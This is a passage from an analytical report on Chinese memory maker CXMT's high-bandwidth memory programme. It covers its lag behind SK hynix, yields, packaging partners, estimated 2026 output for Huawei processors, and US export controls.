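Skipping HBM3 does narrow CXMT's lag behind SK hynix if the resulting product is actually better. A company that can make good HBM3E does not need to prove itself on HBM3 first, and its customers care about the memory they can buy today. But SK hynix learned from failures while shipping HBM3 in volume. CXMT will have to do some of that learning on HBM3E, which is harder to stack, and a lag calculated by subtracting dates does not include the time this will take.

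If CXMT skips HBM3 and never mass-produces it, its HBM3 lag behind SK hynix will grow by a year every year and will not be a meaningful measure of how far behind CXMT is.

### Generations, DRAM process and speed

CXMT looks closer to Samsung and SK hynix when the gap is measured in generations rather than years. 신 (2026), in *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년*, puts it one generation behind but three years behind in technology. One generation is correct for products on sale, since Samsung and SK hynix were selling HBM4 while CXMT was starting on HBM3E. The gap is two generations if samples count, because both Korean companies had sent customers HBM4E by June 2026, with speeds of up to 16 gigabits per second per pin. Over HBM4's 2,048 pins, that would be 4,096 gigabytes per second, more than three times the maximum for standard HBM3E. Generations also differ in how much bandwidth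 they add. In the standard figures, HBM3E has 50% more bandwidth than HBM3, and HBM4 has 67% more than HBM3E.

Comparing DRAM processes gives a longer lag. DRAM makers name each generation of smaller memory cells, and the recent ones are 1z, 1-alpha and 1-beta. Wang considered 1-alpha and 1-beta essential for HBM3E, but Wang and colleagues expected most of CXMT's 2026 output to use its equivalent of 1z, with its version of 1-alpha still to come. Micron introduced 1-alpha in 2021, which suggests a lag of five years or more. This comparison is somewhat unfair to CXMT because it sets most of CXMT's output against Micron's first 1-alpha product. TechInsights found that the density of CXMT's DDR5 in January 2025 matched what the leaders were making in 2021, a gap of about four years.

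Reuters reported in October that, according to one source, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3 than SK hynix's HBM3E in testing. An older process could help explain this result, but CXMT has not disclosed which process it uses for HBM3E.

The source gave no numbers. If "performance" meant speed, the standard figures give a rough ceiling. HBM3 runs at up to 6.4 gigabits a second per pin and SK hynix unveiled its HBM3E at 8, so a speed closer to HBM3's would be below 7.2, or about 922 gigabytes a second per stack. Using the 9.6 gigabits a second in the HBM3E standard instead raises the ceiling to 8, or 1,024 gigabytes a second per stack. Either speed would still be a large improvement on the HBM2E in Huawei's Ascend 910C. CXMT's stacks might also hold more than HBM3 stacks do, since an 8-high HBM3E stack with 24-gigabit dies holds 24 gigabytes, but the capacity of CXMT's dies is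 unknown.

A product that performs like HBM3 should arguably be compared with SK hynix's HBM3, whatever it is called. By that comparison, the lag in mass production is four years and five months, even if Morgan Stanley is right about November. The lag could shrink quickly if CXMT raises the speed. CXMT has already sent customers a second version of its HBM3E, but Reuters' other source said the changes were meant to improve yields, and it is unclear which version the customers had tested.

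## Packaging partners, yields and output

Probably only about a quarter of the HBM dies CXMT makes end up in working stacks. Published estimates of its wafers and yields suggest it will make at most about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 500,000 Huawei AI processors, depending on whether each uses eight stacks or four. CXMT could make more HBM, but ordinary DRAM is more profitable.

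### From wafer to tested stack

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process it calls G4, comparable to the industry's 1z. Wang and colleagues suspect that G4 still yields less than the 85–90% normal for a mature 1z process. HBM dies have lower yields than ordinary DRAM dies on the same process, partly because they are larger. Tom's Hardware puts an HBM3 die at three or four times the size of a DDR5 die. DIGITIMES relayed reports that more than 80% of CXMT's DDR5 dies were good. At an 80% DDR5 yield, if flaws fall evenly across a wafer, a die three times as large would yield about 51%, and one four times as large about 41%. HBM's stricter requirements lower the yield further.

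CXMT is also reportedly struggling with the high-κ metal gate, a transistor design that makes the circuits around the memory cells faster and reduces current leakage. Processor makers have used it for years, but DRAM makers cannot simply copy their method because memory cells tolerate less heat. Zakaria thinks CXMT can solve this with practice, since Chinese suppliers already make most of the equipment.

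The holes for the TSVs are 3 to 5 micrometres wide and less than 100 micrometres deep, according to Zakaria. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC advertises an etcher that can make narrower and deeper holes. The etcher may not perform as well as advertised, and even if it does, it would limit output if it were slow. Some foreign equipment is also available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists TSV etchers from the American company Lam Research as export-controlled, but not those from Japan's Tokyo Electron. It also lists the tools that fill the holes with metal as controlled.

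Thinning depends heavily on Japanese grinders from companies such as DISCO, which face few restrictions. The difficulty is handling the thinned dies, which warp and crack easily, making them harder to bond.

The base die at the bottom of the stack is less of an obstacle for now. DIGITIMES reports that CXMT has passed its base-die technology to contract manufacturers, including Nexchip, which is backed by the Hefei authorities. That would free CXMT's own wafers for memory. Base dies become harder to make at HBM4, when the leading suppliers start to need the more advanced processes used for processors.

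Testing matters most before bonding, when CXMT can still keep a bad die out of the stack. Tom's Hardware warned that a shortage of proper inspection and testing tools would slow yield improvements. Little is known about which of these tools CXMT has.

### Two ways to bond a stack

SK hynix uses mass reflow–moulded underfill (MR-MUF), which heats the whole stack to melt all the solder bumps at once, then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF), in which a machine presses the dies on one at a time with a film between them.

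MR-MUF is faster and produces stacks that shed heat better, according to Zakaria, but it works less well with warped dies. SK hynix had to add a temporary bonding step to deal with the warping. It also spent years developing its moulding compound with the Japanese company Namics, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT would need its own compound. Chinese sources name Huahai Chengke as the supplier, but this is unconfirmed.

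CXMT planned to use MR-MUF for HBM3, according to *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap*, a November 2025 DIGITIMES article by Chen and Li. Zakaria also wrote that CXMT was reportedly adopting it. But seven months after the DIGITIMES article, Wang and colleagues still called the choice between the two methods "debatable". MR-MUF is the better guess for HBM3, though CXMT could have changed its plans, and there is no good evidence about HBM3E.

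Analysts also disagree about whether CXMT can buy bonding machines. Patel and colleagues wrote that export controls restrict advanced bonders from the Korean company Hanmi, while Zakaria wrote that no export controls cover HBM bonding equipment. Any restrictions may not matter much, because Patel and colleagues thought CXMT could run older machines more slowly at little extra cost.

### Who does the work

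Samsung, SK hynix and Micron stack their own HBM. CXMT shares the work with packaging companies, but it has not publicly named its HBM partners, so the descriptions of their HBM roles below come from reporters and analysts.

| Company or site | Role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tongfu Microelectronics | Stacking and packaging | Made samples with CXMT in 2024, per Potkin and Baptista; still a close partner in June 2026, per Wang and colleagues |
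| JCET | TSV and stacking capacity for CXMT's wafers | Building it in September 2025, per Patel and colleagues; no known CXMT product |
| CXMT's Shanghai site | In-house HBM packaging | Planned, per Patel and colleagues; due to open by the end of 2025, per DIGITIMES; opening unconfirmed |
| Nexchip | Base dies | One report, from DIGITIMES |
| Naura | Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | On offer for HBM, per Tom's Hardware; use at CXMT unconfirmed |
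| Maxwell | Hybrid bonding tools, which join copper directly without solder | Developed, per Tom's Hardware; use at CXMT unconfirmed |

The evidence is strongest for Tongfu, because reports two years apart describe the same partnership. Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors*, relaying a Nikkei report, says Tongfu was also sending HBM2 samples to customers. Tongfu does not make memory, so another company must have supplied the dies. CXMT is the obvious candidate, but the article does not name the supplier.

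CXMT's packaging of ordinary memory is much better documented than its HBM packaging. Wang and colleagues report that Xinfeng, a packaging company beside CXMT's Hefei factory, gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT, but they do not link Xinfeng to HBM.

### How much of it works

The most detailed yield estimate is for 8-high HBM3. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues modelled a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70%:

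0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, or about 25% overall.

They expected 12-high stacks to do worse. Four months later, Reuters reported yields of 20% to 30% for CXMT's HBM3E, against about 70% for SK hynix's. If both figures cover the whole process, SK hynix gets about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many good stacks from the same number of dies.

The Reuters figure may not cover the whole process, though. Reuters defined yield as the share of chips coming off the line that meet specifications, and "chips" could mean dies or finished stacks. If it meant dies, and CXMT still lost 30% of its stacks in bonding and packaging, the overall yield would be only 14% to 21%.

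In December, 林 and 장 put the HBM3E yield at 40% in their articles on the Morgan Stanley note. Yields can rise quickly early in production, so CXMT may have improved that much since October. But 40% could also be the front-end yield alone, which multiplied by a back-end yield of 70% would give 28% overall, within the range Reuters reported. Until it is clear which stage the 40% refers to, about a quarter is a reasonable working figure for the overall yield.

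Older claims varied more widely. DIGITIMES mentioned reports in October 2025 that CXMT's HBM3 yield was only slightly below Samsung's. Experts cited by Zakaria around the same time doubted that CXMT's yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026, and their view has proved much more accurate.

Taller stacks would reduce CXMT's output even if its bonding got no worse. If 70% of 8-high stacks survive and each layer fails independently, the survival rate for 12-high stacks is

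0.70^(12/8) ≈ 0.59.

From 1,000 good dies, CXMT would get about 88 working 8-high stacks or 49 working 12-high stacks. The 12-high stacks would hold about 16% less memory in total. The actual loss is probably larger, because heat and warping are worse in taller stacks.

### From wafers to stacks

Wang and colleagues forecast a steep rise in the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM.

| End of year | HBM wafers per month | All DRAM wafers per month | HBM share |
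|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 265,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 350,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 420,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20% |

On this forecast, CXMT would not reach the 50,000 HBM wafers a month it was reportedly considering in August 2024 until 2027.

Turning wafers into stacks requires the number of dies on each wafer, which CXMT has not published. A standard HBM stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres. About 580 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, so with the yields modelled for HBM3,

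580 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.70 ≈ 18 good 8-high stacks per wafer.

If CXMT's dies are larger than this, as the Tom's Hardware comparison with DDR5 suggests, it gets fewer.

CXMT was due to reach 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and a wafer takes months to become a finished product. Multiplying 18 stacks per wafer by 30,000 wafers a month for twelve months, which gives about 6.4 million stacks, would therefore overstate output for 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the processor that uses it, so the stacks in processors finished in 2026 came from wafers started between about August 2025 and July 2026. If wafer starts rose in a straight line during 2026, there were about 118,000 in that period, enough for 2.1 million stacks. Epoch AI found that allowing for the gradual increase in production and the delay cut its own 2026 estimate to a quarter. The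 same reduction here would mean about 90,000 wafers and 1.6 million stacks.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about 2 million stacks for 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. The agreement with this forecast is encouraging but isn't independent confirmation, because the calculation's wafer and yield figures also come from SemiAnalysis. The upper end of the processor range is slightly high. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 processors, and 300,000 would need 2.4 million.

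Actual output in 2026 was probably lower. CXMT was still struggling to supply HBM3 steadily in June and was making HBM3E only in small quantities in August, so many of the wafers started before July probably had lower yields than the yields used in the model. The same calculation for 2027 gives about 7 million stacks even if yields do not improve.

### Why ordinary DRAM pays better

CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary memory. Its average selling price rose roughly 57% that quarter, according to Wang and colleagues.

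CXMT gets less than a third as many bits from an HBM wafer as from a DDR5 wafer, so it has to charge more than three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue, and it still has to pay for the stacking. For example, if a DDR5 wafer sells for $10,000, an HBM wafer with a third as many good bits, sold at twice the price per bit, brings in about $6,700 before packaging costs.

The shortage could push HBM prices high enough to change this. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for foreign HBM bought through unofficial channels, and one of Reuters' sources expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expected CXMT's HBM margins to be very low, and their forecast of rapid growth assumes government pressure. Shareholders could also apply pressure. Alibaba's cloud business owns almost 4% of CXMT, and Alibaba's chip unit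 has been testing CXMT's HBM3E.

### What Huawei can build with it

Epoch AI estimates that HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese producer, could support about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors in 2026. That is 16% of the 1.5 million Ascend processors it expects Huawei to make. It expects another 750,000 to use slower, non-HBM memory and the rest to rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM.

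The figure of 240,000 is close to the 2025 forecast for the 910C, but it requires far less memory. A 950DT has four stacks, so 240,000 of them need 960,000 stacks, about half as many as Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make. The difference is partly because Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets only three-quarters of CXMT's HBM.

The estimate also depends on the capacity of CXMT's dies. Epoch AI assumes the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, with 24 gigabytes in each 8-high stack. This would require 24-gigabit dies, and it is not known whether CXMT's dies hold that much. With 16-gigabit dies, CXMT would need 12-high stacks, which are harder for it to make.

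Epoch AI expects Huawei's output of computing power to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Memory is expected to account for less of the gap over time. Nvidia is forecast to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. By then, Nvidia's much faster processors would account for nearly as much of the gap as memory does. The forecast uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates, so Huawei would fall further behind if CXMT moved wafers to HBM more slowly than estimated.

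### What the US restricts

The US Commerce Department's rule of 2 December 2024 controls exports to China of any HBM stack with more than 2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per square millimetre. A typical HBM2E stack has about 4, so the rule covers HBM2E as well as later generations. It also covers HBM made in South Korea, because the factories there use American technology. Suppliers had until 31 December to comply fully. The same package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment. The package limits the tools CXMT can buy but does not prohibit it from making HBM.

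CXMT is on one US list but apparently not on a more important one. The Pentagon has listed it as a Chinese military company since January 2025, a designation that can restrict government contracts and damage its reputation. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports that, according to the company's lawsuit, the Pentagon published a notice removing CXMT in February 2026 and withdrew the notice the same day. The Pentagon kept CXMT on the list in June, and CXMT sued in August.

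Being on the Commerce Department's Entity List would harm CXMT more, because American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods and technology to anyone on it. CXMT was not on the list in September 2025 and probably still was not in November 2026. That month, Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Secretary to deny CXMT access to American technology, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). The same day, Shepardson (2026) reported in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* that lawmakers were criticising the administration for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a key trade blacklist.

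### Controls or skill

Patel and colleagues argue that export controls have worked. They estimate that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. That is strong evidence that losing foreign HBM hurt Huawei, but it does not show that a lack of tools is holding CXMT back. They also call the sanctions on CXMT "flimsy" and note that CXMT had stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024.

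Zakaria attributes CXMT's near-term problems mostly to limited skill in working with the new transistor design, controlling warping and finding the right moulding compound. The leading suppliers can buy the best equipment and still have trouble with 12-high HBM4, which supports this view. Wang and colleagues blame both limited equipment and limited know-how for CXMT's low front-end yields.

For HBM3 and HBM3E, skill probably limits yield more than access to tools does, although the export controls also make skill harder to acquire, since engineers learn by running large numbers of wafers through good tools. Access to tools should matter more for later generations. China cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced tools for printing chip patterns. Micron reached 1-beta, two steps beyond 1z, without them. Zakaria expects CXMT to be able to do the same but to stall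 at the next step, 1-gamma, which would put HBM4E largely out of reach.
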